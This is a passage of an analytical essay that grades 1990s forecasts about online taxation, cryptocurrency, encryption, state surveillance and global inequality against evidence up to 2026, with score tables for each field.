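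The claim that tax collectors would be unable to capture encrypted transactions gets 0. It is closest to true for cryptocurrency that people hold themselves, outside banks and exchanges. Most Norwegian owners of cryptocurrency have not declared it, although the majority owed little tax on it. Governments have responded as they did to Swiss banks. Under a standard the OECD finished in 2023, crypto exchanges and brokers identify their customers and report their trades. Firms in the EU, Britain and several dozen other places began collecting the data in January 2026, and tax offices will start to exchange it in 2027. The rules apply to companies, so they don't cover trades that people make directly with each other.

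The claim about the world's largest economy also scores 0. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade agency, estimated in 2019 that the digital economy made up between 4.5% and 15.5% of world GDP, depending on how broadly it is defined. The American economy made up about 24%. Online sales exceeded American GDP, but the two aren't comparable because sales figures count the same goods again each time one firm sells them to another.

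### Taxing online trade

Officials also made forecasts about the internet, usually duller ones. At a conference in Ottawa in October 1998, ministers from OECD countries endorsed a framework for taxing electronic commerce. They said that the principles for taxing ordinary trade should also apply online, and that existing rules could implement them at that stage. They also agreed that consumption should be taxed in the country where it takes place.

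In the 1990s, taxes on online sales across borders were hard to enforce. A customer in Spain who downloaded software from an American company was supposed to pay value added tax (VAT), but the company had no reason to collect it. In 2003 the EU required foreign sellers of digital products to register in one member country and charge VAT at the rate of the customer's own country. Since 2021 it has also made large marketplaces responsible for VAT on many goods that foreign merchants sell through them, so officials can deal with one platform instead of thousands of small sellers. In the United States, a state could make a seller collect sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2018.

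The OECD's forecast gets a 2, because most online trade now bears the same taxes as other trade. The forecast was less accurate about taxes on profits. Under the traditional rules, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or a factory. But a company without one can sell advertising seen by millions of people in France. France, Britain and several other countries have therefore imposed special taxes on the revenue of large digital companies, the kind of separate treatment the ministers had hoped to avoid.

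The US Treasury had identified this problem in its 1996 paper but expected a different outcome. Countries can tax income where a company earns it (taxation by source) or where the company or its owner is based (taxation by residence). The Treasury thought electronic commerce would make it hard to tell where a company earned its income, so taxation by residence would probably "assume even greater importance". It also said taxation by source "could lose its rationale", but that forecast is too hedged to score.

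Online companies liked the paper. Washington Technology's *Inside Washington Online Treasury* (1997) reported that executives welcomed its caution and its advice to treat online commerce much like any other kind. Tax scholars had more doubts. Avi-Yonah, in *International Taxation of Electronic Commerce*, treated the paper as a plan for residence-based taxation and proposed alternatives. The economist Charles McLure, who drew on this work, pointed out that the United States was by far the largest exporter of electronic commerce and would gain most from taxing companies at home. In *Alternatives to the Concept of Permanent Establishment* (2000), he argued that other countries would hardly agree to that. He also thought the plan was technically naive, because a company can choose its residence more easily than where its customers live, and a new company can set itself up in a tax haven from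 the start.

McLure suggested that a country should be able to tax a foreign firm once its sales there exceed a certain amount, even if it has no office there. Governments negotiated over a similar idea for much of the 2010s and early 2020s but did not bring a treaty into force. Contrary to the Treasury's forecast, the countries where customers live have asked for more tax on company profits. But taxation by residence has grown stronger for individuals, because their home countries now receive information about their foreign accounts. The Treasury's forecast scores 1.

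### Falling company tax rates and moving profits

Davidson and Rees-Mogg's predictions about competition between governments have better support. The average tax rate on company profits fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.2% in 2020, and was still 21.2% in 2026, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026). The decline had begun in the 1980s, so extending the existing trend would also have predicted it.

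Profits also moved to countries with low taxes. A company can transfer its patents and trademarks to a subsidiary in Ireland or Bermuda, then have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. The payments reduce profits where taxes are high and increase them where taxes are low. Tax offices are supposed to check that the price is what an unrelated company would pay, but a patent that nobody else owns often has no market price, a difficulty that McLure expected electronic commerce to make worse. The EU Tax Observatory estimated that multinational companies shifted about $1 trillion to tax havens in 2022, or 35% of the profits they made outside their home countries. Governments lost revenue equal to nearly a tenth of what they collect in corporate income tax. Companies do this through their published accounts and with the help of large accounting firms, which is much less risky for them than a plan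 that relied on concealment.

Despite all this, taxes on company profits rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). Poor countries gained most. In low-income jurisdictions, revenue from these taxes rose from 0.8% of GDP to 3.1%, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). Profits grew faster than the rest of the economy in many countries, and governments often removed tax reliefs when they cut rates. Ireland did especially well by competing on tax. It charged a low rate, and taxes on company profits grew from 11.7% of its revenue in 2000 to 21.5% in 2023.

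The Economist forecast in 1997 that mobile income would become harder to tax, so the tax burden would shift to things that cannot move. This forecast scores 1. Tax rates changed as it predicted, and revenue from VAT and social security contributions in OECD countries has grown since 2000. But revenue from company profits, which are very mobile, grew faster than either, and revenue from property, which is the hardest to move, stayed the same.

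The OECD's 1998 report on harmful tax competition similarly warned that tax havens and special regimes for mobile business would erode other countries' revenue and push taxes onto labour, property and consumption. It said no country could deal with this alone, and asked governments to publish their rules and exchange information. Luxembourg and Switzerland refused to endorse the report, and the project lost much of its force in 2001, when the new American administration objected to parts of it. Governments carried out most of its plan for exchanging information only after the 2008 financial crisis, when they needed money, and after the United States had acted by itself. The report scores 1 because it was right about where profits would go but wrong about the overall effect on revenue.

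In 2021, more than 130 governments went further and agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country. The rule covers groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more. If such a group earns €100 million in a country where it pays 5%, it owes another €10 million, leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings. The country where it made the profit can collect this first. If that country does not, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it. A tax haven therefore gains little by refusing to collect the tax, because another government will collect it instead.

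The Tax Foundation, an American research group, counted 29 countries that had adopted all three parts by 2025. Another 12 had adopted only the first. One was Bermuda, which had never taxed company profits before. According to the tax news site Regfollower, the OECD thinks the prospect of the minimum tax may have helped stop the fall in corporate rates.

The agreement has since weakened. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a club of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parents from the second and third parts, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries behind the minimum tax accepted the exemption in January 2026. American companies still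 have to pay the top-up where they make their profits if the local government charges one. If it doesn't, no other government can collect the money under the agreement. The United States does have its own, somewhat different minimum tax on foreign profits. One powerful state was able to change the rules for its own companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states in general were losing power.

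### Private digital money

Cryptographic money is the book's most impressive technical forecast. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected money to consist of "mathematical algorithms that have no physical existence", and bitcoin appeared twelve years later, in 2009. David Chaum's earlier digital cash needed a bank to sign each coin, and his company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998. Bitcoin works without a bank because thousands of computers keep copies of the same public ledger. The owner of a coin transfers it by signing a message with a private key. The software limits the supply to 21 million coins, so no government can create more.

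The forecast that private money would "supersede" government money has not come true. All cryptocurrencies together were worth roughly $3 trillion at the end of 2025, while Americans alone held about $22 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar accounts. Even this comparison overstates cryptocurrency's use as money, since most people who own bitcoin hold it as an investment and few spend it. El Salvador tried to change that in 2021 by requiring businesses to accept bitcoin. Most people kept using dollars, and in 2025 the government made acceptance voluntary as part of a deal for a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

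People rarely use bitcoin as everyday money, partly because its price moves too much for wages or rent. Governments also require people to pay their taxes in national currency, so everybody needs some. The United States and many other countries tax the gain whenever somebody spends bitcoin that has risen in value, which makes buying a coffee with it tedious.

Private digital money that holds a steady value does exist, in the form of stablecoins. A company issues a token, promises to exchange it for a dollar, and keeps dollars or US government debt in reserve. Stablecoins were worth about $300 billion at the end of 2025, and nearly all of them were tied to the dollar. People in Argentina and Nigeria use them to escape their own governments' inflation, much as the book foresaw. But they still rely on another government's currency, and the issuers help finance the United States by buying its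 debt.

Cryptocurrency has not protected the rich from inflation the way Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected, so this forecast gets 0. Inflation in the United States reached 9% in 2022, its highest rate in forty years, and bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value that year. People who bought early and held on have made enormous gains, but someone who moved her savings into bitcoin when consumer prices began to rise would have done much worse than someone who kept dollars.

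Milton Friedman made a more modest forecast in a 1999 interview. He said that the internet would be a major force for reducing the role of government, and that the one thing missing was a reliable form of electronic cash, which would soon arrive. It would let two people exchange money online without knowing each other's identity. Bitcoin came ten years later and does almost what he described, except that its ledger is public and investigators can often work out who owns a coin. Newer coins such as Monero hide more, though few shops accept them. Friedman gets 1 for foreseeing the technology, but government has not become smaller as a result.

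### The scores

| Forecast | Counted | Mark | Direction | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: mobile high earners escape tax | Yes | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Wrong |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: private money displaces national currencies | Yes | 0 | Right | Too large | None given | Partly right |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: welfare states collapse | Yes | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Wrong |
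| The Economist: tax burden moves to what cannot leave | Yes | 1 | Partly right | None given | None given | Partly right |
| OECD: existing principles work for online trade | Yes | 2 | Right | None given | None given | Right |
| Friedman: electronic cash shrinks government | Yes | 1 | Partly right | None given | Too early | Wrong |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: encryption hides transactions from tax | No | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
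| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: cyberspace has the largest economy | No | 0 | Right | Too large | Wrong | Partly right |
| US Treasury: taxation by residence gains | No | 1 | Partly right | None given | None given | Partly right |
| OECD: harmful competition erodes revenue | No | 1 | Partly right | Too large | None given | Partly right |

One of the six counted forecasts was right, and it predicted the least change. A baseline forecast of no change would also have been right about high earners, national currencies and the welfare state.

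### Is the collapse only delayed?

An admirer of the book could answer that it was right about the direction of change and wrong only about the speed. In 1990, twelve OECD countries had an annual tax on people's total wealth. Only a handful still have one, partly because rich people and their money can leave. British campaigners want such a tax, but Tax Policy Associates' *Wealth taxes* (2025) argues that it would reduce investment and give the rich strong reasons to leave or move their capital abroad. The American exemption from the minimum tax shows that agreements between governments can break down. If more people keep cryptocurrency in their own wallets and spend it directly, tax offices will also have fewer companies to ask for information.

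Parts of this are convincing. Davidson and Rees-Mogg gave no date for the fall in tax capacity, so the 0 is provisional. But a claim that has not come true gets no credit for possibly being early, and the figures give little sign that this one will come true. Revenue is at a record, and the share of offshore wealth that escapes tax appears to have fallen even as encryption became widespread. Wealth taxes are hard to collect from people who can leave, but they are only one kind of tax. Tax Policy Associates itself thinks there are better ways to fix the British tax system, and that view assumes the state can still tax people in other ways.

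Better evidence for a delayed collapse would be a long fall in the tax that high earners pay in several large countries, despite their governments' attempts to reverse it. A fall that followed tax cuts would not count, since the next parliament could undo the cuts.

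## Forecasts about surveillance and encryption

Encryption now protects most private messages from eavesdroppers, as the Cypherpunks hoped. But companies record where people go, whom they contact and what they buy, and police and intelligence agencies can get those records. Tax offices have kept track of income in a similar way, because employers, banks and platforms report it to them.

The total of twenty-four forecasts includes the six surveillance forecasts in the original table. This section also scores three statements that are not included in that total: the FBI's warning that encryption would ruin police work, Peter Huber's argument that networked screens would free people from the state George Orwell imagined, and Davidson and Rees-Mogg's claim that governments could repress the new technology only temporarily.

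### Forecasts that the state would go blind

In his 1988 manifesto, Timothy May expected that within ten years faster computers would make untraceable communication and trade unstoppable. *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* (December 1994) explains why he thought governments could not prevent this. Even if a government tapped every connection, people could encrypt messages on their own computers before sending them. To stop private communication, a government would have to inspect nearly every computer and connection, including those abroad.

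May could point to anonymous remailers, which remove the sender's name from an email and pass it on. A careful user sends a message through several in turn so that no one operator knows both the sender and the recipient. About 20 of the more secure kind were running, and May expected hundreds within a few years. He was more cautious here than in the manifesto, making "no bold predictions" about rapid change and calling digital money "probably the weakest link". His fellow Cypherpunk Eric Hughes had predicted in 1993 that encryption would spread across the world and bring anonymous payments with it.

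Huber, a lawyer and telecommunications expert, made the optimistic case in *Orwell's Revenge* (1994). He scanned Orwell's works into a computer and rewrote *1984* using Orwell's own sentences. According to Reason's *Orwell That Ends Well*, the telescreens that the state uses to watch everyone in the original can all connect to one another in Huber's version, and hackers learn to shut off the propaganda and speak among themselves. The ministries cannot stop the hackers because the ministries have killed or imprisoned the engineers who understood the network. A year later Huber wrote that Orwell's world of "computer and communications monopolies" would not return "in our lifetime", according to Elon University. The reviewer in Reason went further and thought no serious person could still believe that computers favoured the state. The book's publisher, Simon & Schuster, advertises that Mark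 Zuckerberg later chose it for his public reading list.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected encryption to put private dealings beyond governments' reach. They thought states would respond by sabotaging useful technologies and infiltrating businesses that helped people escape. They expected these measures to "work only temporarily, if at all".

FBI director Louis Freeh feared much the same future. In *Encryption*, Freeh (1997) told the Senate that widespread encryption without a spare key for the police "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". His evidence was thin. Encryption had frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-approved interceptions in 1996, up from 5 the year before. Over three years, the share of the FBI's computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 2% to 7%. Two of his examples were an already convicted spy and a terrorist whose laptop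 the police had seized when they arrested him.

May and Freeh therefore agreed about what would happen if encryption spread, but disagreed about whether governments could stop the spread of encryption that had no spare key.

### Forecasts that watching would get easier

In a 1994 Wired article defending the government's encryption policy, Stewart Baker, the former top lawyer at the National Security Agency, argued that the biggest threat to privacy was information that people reveal willingly. For instance, a woman gives a bank her financial details to get a mortgage, and the details end up with a business rival or her ex-husband's lawyer. Encryption cannot prevent this because the bank has to be able to read the details.

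*The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of David Brin's 1998 book, described two cities "ten or twenty years from now" with a camera on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought no law could keep cameras and databases out of people's lives, but that it was still undecided who would control them. He also doubted that encryption would help much if a tiny flying camera could watch someone type. He mentioned that Swiss police had already used a phone company's records to track mobile phone users to within a few hundred metres.

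In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig predicted that much of the control online would come from commercial technology, backed by law. His Harvard Magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, explains why. The internet's basic software moves data without checking who sent it or what it contains, which makes behaviour online hard to regulate. But shops want to know who is paying, so Lessig expected companies to add ways of identifying people. In a review of the book, Nadel, a lawyer at the US communications regulator, noted that this would also make other conduct easier to regulate, even though the shops did not intend it.

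### Clipper and the fight over keys

The US government had tried to settle the matter before most people were online. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. The chip encrypted each call with a temporary key and sent a copy of that key with the call, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two government agencies each held half of the second key. Agents with legal authority to tap the phone could get both halves, decrypt the temporary key and listen.

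The Clipper chip had little support outside the government. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held, and in a poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace the locked copy of the key with a fake. The chip accepted the fake and encrypted the call as usual, but agents could not use the fake to decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the administration moved on to a scheme it called key recovery, in which a bank or another private company could hold the spare keys.

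Two forecasts now contradicted each other. May had written that people would bypass Clipper and any later escrow scheme. Freeh replied to such arguments that key recovery could become the worldwide standard if government and industry supported it, though he conceded that some criminals would always use something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records that in September 1997 he went further and raised the possibility of requiring key recovery in all encryption products made in or imported into the United States. *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls*, by the journalist McCullagh (1997), reports that he also wanted network companies to be able to decrypt messages immediately. The next day a Justice Department official told Congress that much of the world was coming to agree on key recovery (Litt, 1997, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*).

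May was right about the outcome, but less so about the reason. Congress did not require key recovery, France lifted most of its restrictions on encryption in 1999, and the United States dropped most of its export controls in January 2000. He thought the technology made this inevitable, but software companies that were losing foreign sales lobbied hard for it, and campaigners fought for it in Congress and the courts.

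Encryption then spread further than the Cypherpunks had spread it by themselves. Browsers now load most web pages over encrypted connections. In 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for its billion users, which means that only the sender and the recipient of a message hold the keys. It now has more than three billion users.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Suppose a woman sends an encrypted message to a clinic. Nobody else can read it, but the messaging company can see which number she contacted and when. Her phone company knows roughly where she was from the mast her phone was using. If she pays by card, the bank knows the amount and the recipient. She may also have backed up her messages to a company's servers without encryption. A court can order each company to hand over what it has, and data brokers sell some location records to anyone who pays, including governments.

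These records about communications are often called metadata, and they can reveal as much as the content. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of location records for 1.5 million mobile phone users. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. In 2016 researchers at Stanford University used the call and text records of about 800 volunteers to infer that one had a heart condition and another owned a particular kind of rifle. Metadata is also easier to search than speech because it consists of numbers, times and places that a computer can sort.

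May's account of open and closed computers left out the companies in the middle. He wrote that a Finnish remailer with a single operator was beyond the reach of courts in most countries. Within about two months, after a complaint from the Church of Scientology, Finnish police made the operator identify a user. The operator closed the service in 1996. May was correct that an American court could not order the operator to act, but a Finnish court could.

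A company that keeps few records has little to hand over. In 2016 an American grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal, an encrypted messaging service, which could produce only the dates when the account was created and last used. Signal is a non-profit and sells no advertising. Most companies keep records because they need them for billing, security or advertising, which is close to what Lessig expected.

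### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. The first one published was a court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls every day. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. Other documents showed that the NSA obtained stored emails and files from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies, and that it collected nearly five billion phone location records a day around the world.

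The NSA spent about $250 million a year on a programme to attack encryption, which included persuading companies to weaken their products, much as Davidson and Rees-Mogg had predicted. But it often collected data without having to break encryption. For example, it copied data travelling between Google's data centres, because Google had not yet encrypted those links. Snowden said that strong encryption worked if people used it properly, but that the NSA could often break into the computers at either end.

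The documents undermine Lessig's claim in his preface that a "spying and invasive Net controlled by Washington is not our future", because Americans had learned from Orwell and Stalin to resist it. Americans had not noticed the surveillance that the documents revealed. His main forecast held up better, since the NSA got much of its material from companies that had collected it for their own purposes.

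Publicity led technology companies to encrypt more of their traffic, and in 2015 it led Congress to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The narrower programme that replaced it still gathered 434 million call records in 2018 from orders concerning 11 targets. The NSA shut that programme down in 2019.

### Police work without the keys

Encryption without key recovery has been in wide use for years, so Freeh's warning has had a long test. Such encryption has blocked some investigations. American judges approved 2,937 wiretaps in 2018, and investigators reported encryption in about 200 of them and usually could not break it. That count understates the problem, because police seldom ask to tap a service whose messages they know they cannot read.

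The FBI has exaggerated the number of locked phones it could not open. It said there were almost 7,800 in 2017, then admitted that it had counted some of them several times. The Washington Post put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000.

Police found other methods. In 2020 French and Dutch officers broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and obtained more than 115 million conversations. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 6,558 resulting arrests by 2023. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, ANOM, whose roughly 12,000 phones copied every message to the police. Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that governments would infiltrate such businesses, but not how well this would work.

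Two US measures do not appear to show a devastating loss in the police's ability to fight crime. Reported violent crime fell by about 40% per head between 1997 and 2024, but many things affect crime, so this does not prove that encryption did no harm. The share of murders that police solve measures their ability more directly. It fell from about 66% to 61%, continuing a decline that began in the 1960s.

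### Disputes over access in 2025 and 2026

Governments are still seeking access to encrypted data. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers had protected with its strongest cloud encryption, for which Apple holds no keys. Apple then withdrew the feature from British customers. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand, but British newspapers reported in October that the government had issued a new order covering only British users. The first order did not get Britain a back door, but it did reduce encryption there, since Apple can read ordinary cloud backups and hand them over.

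A 2022 European Union proposal would have let authorities order messaging services to scan for images of child abuse. On an encrypted service, the scanning would have to happen on the user's phone before the message was sent. After years of argument, member governments agreed in November 2025 on a version without compulsory scanning, and talks with the European Parliament continued into 2026. In March 2025, France's National Assembly rejected a requirement for access to encrypted messages.

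By December 2024, Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies and reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That month, American security officials, including one from the FBI, advised people to use encrypted messaging. Cryptographers had warned in 1997 that any store of spare encryption keys would attract thieves. The breach illustrated their point, although the wiretap systems did not hold encryption keys.

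Autocracies can act more directly against encryption. In February 2026, Russia blocked WhatsApp and urged people to switch to Max, a state-backed messaging app. In Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, using encryption can itself attract police attention. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app in 2019 and found that it treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs.

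### Cameras and files

Brin's 1998 forecast started from a figure of 300,000 surveillance cameras in Britain. In 2013 a British industry group estimated that the country had four to six million, most of them private. The research firm IHS Markit expected the world to have more than a billion by the end of 2021, over half of them in China.

Cameras reduced crime less than Brin predicted. He wrote that street crime would nearly vanish from both of his cities, and cited King's Lynn in England, where crime in the surveilled areas had reportedly fallen to a seventieth of its earlier level. In a 2019 review of forty years of research, the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues found that cameras reduced crime by about 13% on average and had no clear effect on violent crime.

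Neither of his cities matches what happened. Most people cannot look through police cameras, but nearly everyone carries a camera that can film the police. A teenager's video of George Floyd's death in 2020 contradicted the first police statement and helped convict an officer of murder. In *Privacy and Power*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) rejected the idea that openness works equally well in both directions. He argued that access to government records fosters liberty, whereas watching everyone without a warrant fosters control. The evidence from China supports him, since citizens there have gained little power to watch officials in return.

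Democracies also watch people on a large scale. In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance, such as facial recognition, in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries can more easily afford the equipment, and his count doesn't measure how countries use it.

Much surveillance has moved to stored data. American authorities made roughly 9,000 requests to Google for users' data in 2010 and about 100,000 in 2021, when judges approved only 2,245 wiretaps. The number of foreigners whose communications the United States targets through American companies rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024.

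Laws can still restrain a democratic government. The FBI searched foreign intelligence for information about Americans nearly three million times in 2021. After courts and Congress objected and the rules changed, it did so 5,518 times in 2024. China uses the same technology with far fewer limits. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after protests. Fine weather, which tends to bring protesters out, then produced less unrest in the places that had bought more.

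### Marking the forecasts

May scores 1. His claim that governments would fail to stop untraceable communication was correct and would score 2 on its own. His claim about untraceable trade would score 0, because it missed his ten-year date by more than a decade. Large online drug markets appeared only after bitcoin, they remain tiny next to ordinary commerce, and police keep finding the people who run them. Hughes also scores 1, because encryption spread everywhere but anonymous payment did not.

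Baker gets 2. Nobody can measure the "biggest" threat exactly, but requests for stored data far outnumber wiretaps, and his mortgage example shows he meant data people hand to companies for some other purpose. Davidson and Rees-Mogg get 0, because encryption did not put most private dealings out of reach. Their separate claim about repression gets 1, because American controls on encryption lasted only until 2000 but Chinese controls on the network have lasted a quarter of a century.

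Brin gets 2 for the spread of cameras and databases. His question about who would look through them is not a forecast. Lessig also gets 2, because websites routinely identify their visitors through accounts, payments and tracking files, and since July 2025 British law has required pornography sites to check ages. Lessig noted that software could prove that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else, but that companies would not build it unless customers or the law demanded it. EU law now requires member governments to offer a digital wallet with this ability by the end of 2026.

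One of Lessig's examples proved wrong at first. He expected the record industry to restrict copying of music files, but by 2009 Apple was selling music without copy protection. Streaming services, which log every song a listener plays, later gave the industry much of the control it had wanted.

Freeh scores 0. Huber also scores 0, because a few companies dominate search and social networks, and Xinjiang has something close to telescreens. Educom Review's *Peter Huber* (1994) gives a broader version of his view, that technology provides more freedom than it takes. That version can't be graded without some way to add up the freedom gained and lost.

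| Forecast | Counted | Mark | Direction | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May: untraceable communication and trade | Yes | 1 | Partly right | Too large | Too early | Partly right |
| Hughes: encryption brings anonymous payments | Yes | 1 | Right | Too large | None given | Partly right |
| Baker: the threat is what people reveal | Yes | 2 | Right | None given | None given | Right |
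| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: private dealings out of reach | Yes | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Wrong |
| Brin: cheap, universal surveillance | Yes | 2 | Right | Roughly right | Roughly right | Right |
| Lessig: a network that is easier to control | Yes | 2 | Right | None given | None given | Right |
| Freeh: encryption devastates police work | No | 0 | Partly right | Too large | None given | Wrong |
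| Huber: no return of Orwell's world | No | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Wrong |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: repression works only for a time | No | 1 | Partly right | None given | None given | Partly right |

Three of the six counted forecasts were right, more than in either of the previous fields. "No change" would have been a poor forecast, because encryption and surveillance grew enormously. Extending the trend in camera sales would have matched Brin's forecast. Lessig had less of a trend to extend, since most websites in 1999 had little information about their visitors, so his success is better evidence of good reasoning than Brin's.

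### What AI did to the cost of watching

The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and some 180,000 informers in 1989, together about one for every sixty residents. Following people had become cheap long before recent advances in AI. Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated in 2014 that following a suspect with a team of five cars cost $275 an hour, whereas tracking the suspect's phone through the phone company could cost as little as four cents an hour. Understanding what people said was still expensive, because somebody had to listen or read.

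Language models have removed much of that cost. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy used one to grade old Hacker News discussions for about six cents each. At that price, reading a million conversations would cost roughly $60,000. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need about ninety working years. In 2025 OpenAI banned apparently Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop or promote tools for monitoring social media. The same year, Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to find foreign students whose posts appeared to support Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas.

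Recognising faces also takes much less labour than it once did. In the year to September 2025, London's police used software to compare more than three million passing faces with lists of wanted people, which officers could not have done from memory. They made 962 arrests and counted 10 false alerts, eight of which involved black people.

AI has done less to remove other limits on surveillance. An officer still has to stop the person a camera identifies. Someone has to check whether a suspicious post was a joke, and even a small error rate produces many false accusations when a government screens a whole population. The state also needs access to the data and to a capable model, and the model's supplier may object, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

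Chatbots have also created a new store of private information. People ask them about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Encryption protects the conversation on its way to the company, which normally has to decrypt it to answer. In 2025 an American court handling a copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep even conversations that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

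## Forecasts about inequality and work

Davidson and Rees-Mogg were wrong about taxation, but they could still have been right about who would get rich. They expected computers to reward talented people wherever they lived and to leave ordinary workers in rich countries worse off. Other writers expected large rewards for people at the top without expecting the state to fail, and two predicted prosperity for nearly everyone.

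This section scores all six inequality forecasts in the original table. It also scores a 1996 essay by the economist Paul Krugman and the list of possible disasters that Wired printed beside "The Long Boom", but neither counts towards the twenty-four.

### What the forecasters expected

Frank and Cook argued in 1995 that winner-take-all markets, long familiar in recorded music, were spreading from sport and entertainment to law, banking, publishing and management. The Social Science Library's summary of their book's opening chapter lists new technology, growing world trade and changes in social norms as the causes.

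Davidson and Rees-Mogg cited Frank and Cook's book and went further, predicting that incomes would become "more unequal within jurisdictions and more equal between them". To explain the growing inequality within jurisdictions, they borrowed a comparison from Otto Ammon, a German writer of the 1890s, who likened the spread of human abilities to the totals of thrown dice. Four dice can fall in 1,296 ways, and only 35 of these add up to less than 8. If a useful job requires a score of 8, about 3% of people cannot do one. If computers raise the requirement to 12, 310 throws fall short, or 24%. At the top, raising the requirement from 16 to 20 cuts the share of people who qualify from 34% to 5%.

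Davidson and Rees-Mogg admitted that these numbers were hypothetical. The arithmetic is sound because most people are near the middle, so a small rise in the standard excludes many of them. But the argument assumes that people cannot learn more and that machines never make a job easier.

They also expected steady jobs to disappear. They relied on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies hire employees because finding and supervising a separate contractor for every task costs too much. Computers would reduce that cost, so companies would break up into temporary projects, like film productions, and jobs would turn into "piece work". This would leave a "more or less unemployable underclass". Rifkin, on the political left, also expected machines to destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared.

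Krugman thought office workers had more reason to worry than manual workers. *White Collars Turn Blue*, which he wrote for The New York Times Magazine as if looking back from 2096, describes a world where computers and cheap foreign labour have eliminated most routine office work. Degrees have lost much of their value, while carpenters and carers do well. He reasoned that when an economy gets very good at producing something, it becomes cheap, as food did, and that this would happen to information. He also expected "no robot plumbers", because computers would still lack the common sense needed to deal with the physical world.

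Schwartz and Leyden quantified their long boom forecast in a 1999 book with Joel Hyatt. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*, the forecast depended on growth of 4% to 6% a year, with rising wages and low unemployment, and they expected prosperity to be widespread by 2020.

### Incomes between countries

The income gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed, as forecast, though it has not disappeared. In 1997 output per head in the United States, adjusted for prices, was roughly fifteen times China's and twenty times India's. By 2024 it was about three times China's and eight times India's. Davidson and Rees-Mogg used a cruder comparison, in which the richest 15% of the world's people had an average income 21 times that of everyone else. In a similar comparison today, average income in the World Bank's high-income countries is about eight times that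 in the rest of the world.

This forecast was also harder to make than most of the book's successful ones. Davidson and Rees-Mogg cited an estimate that average income in the richest countries was 11 times that in the poorest in 1870 and 52 times in 1985. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected the gap to widen. The economists Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian found in 2021 that poor countries, on average, began to grow faster than rich ones only around the mid-1990s. The forecast was easier for anyone who gave more weight to populous countries, because China had already been growing quickly for almost twenty years.

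The book was mostly wrong about the cause. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought bad government kept countries poor, and that the internet would let people get around it even if their rulers didn't improve. China instead grew under a powerful state that built roads, ports and power stations, and it exported mostly physical goods. Argentina, which they recommended as a place to do business, has since defaulted on its debts three times.

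India fits their theory better. They predicted that a firm in Toronto could employ a bookkeeper in Bangalore, and that a bank could hire 27 Indian stock analysts for the price of one on Wall Street. India now exports a lot of office work, but the information technology industry employs only about 1% of Indian workers. Mobile phones also helped people get around poor infrastructure, as they expected. In 2016 the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, had lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. The Kenyan state partly owned the company that ran the service.

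The narrowing of global income inequality may not last. China's average income is now slightly above the world average, so further growth there will no longer bring the world's incomes closer together. For the narrowing to continue, incomes in Sub-Saharan Africa would have to grow faster, but the region's output per head has barely grown since the mid-2010s.

### Incomes within countries

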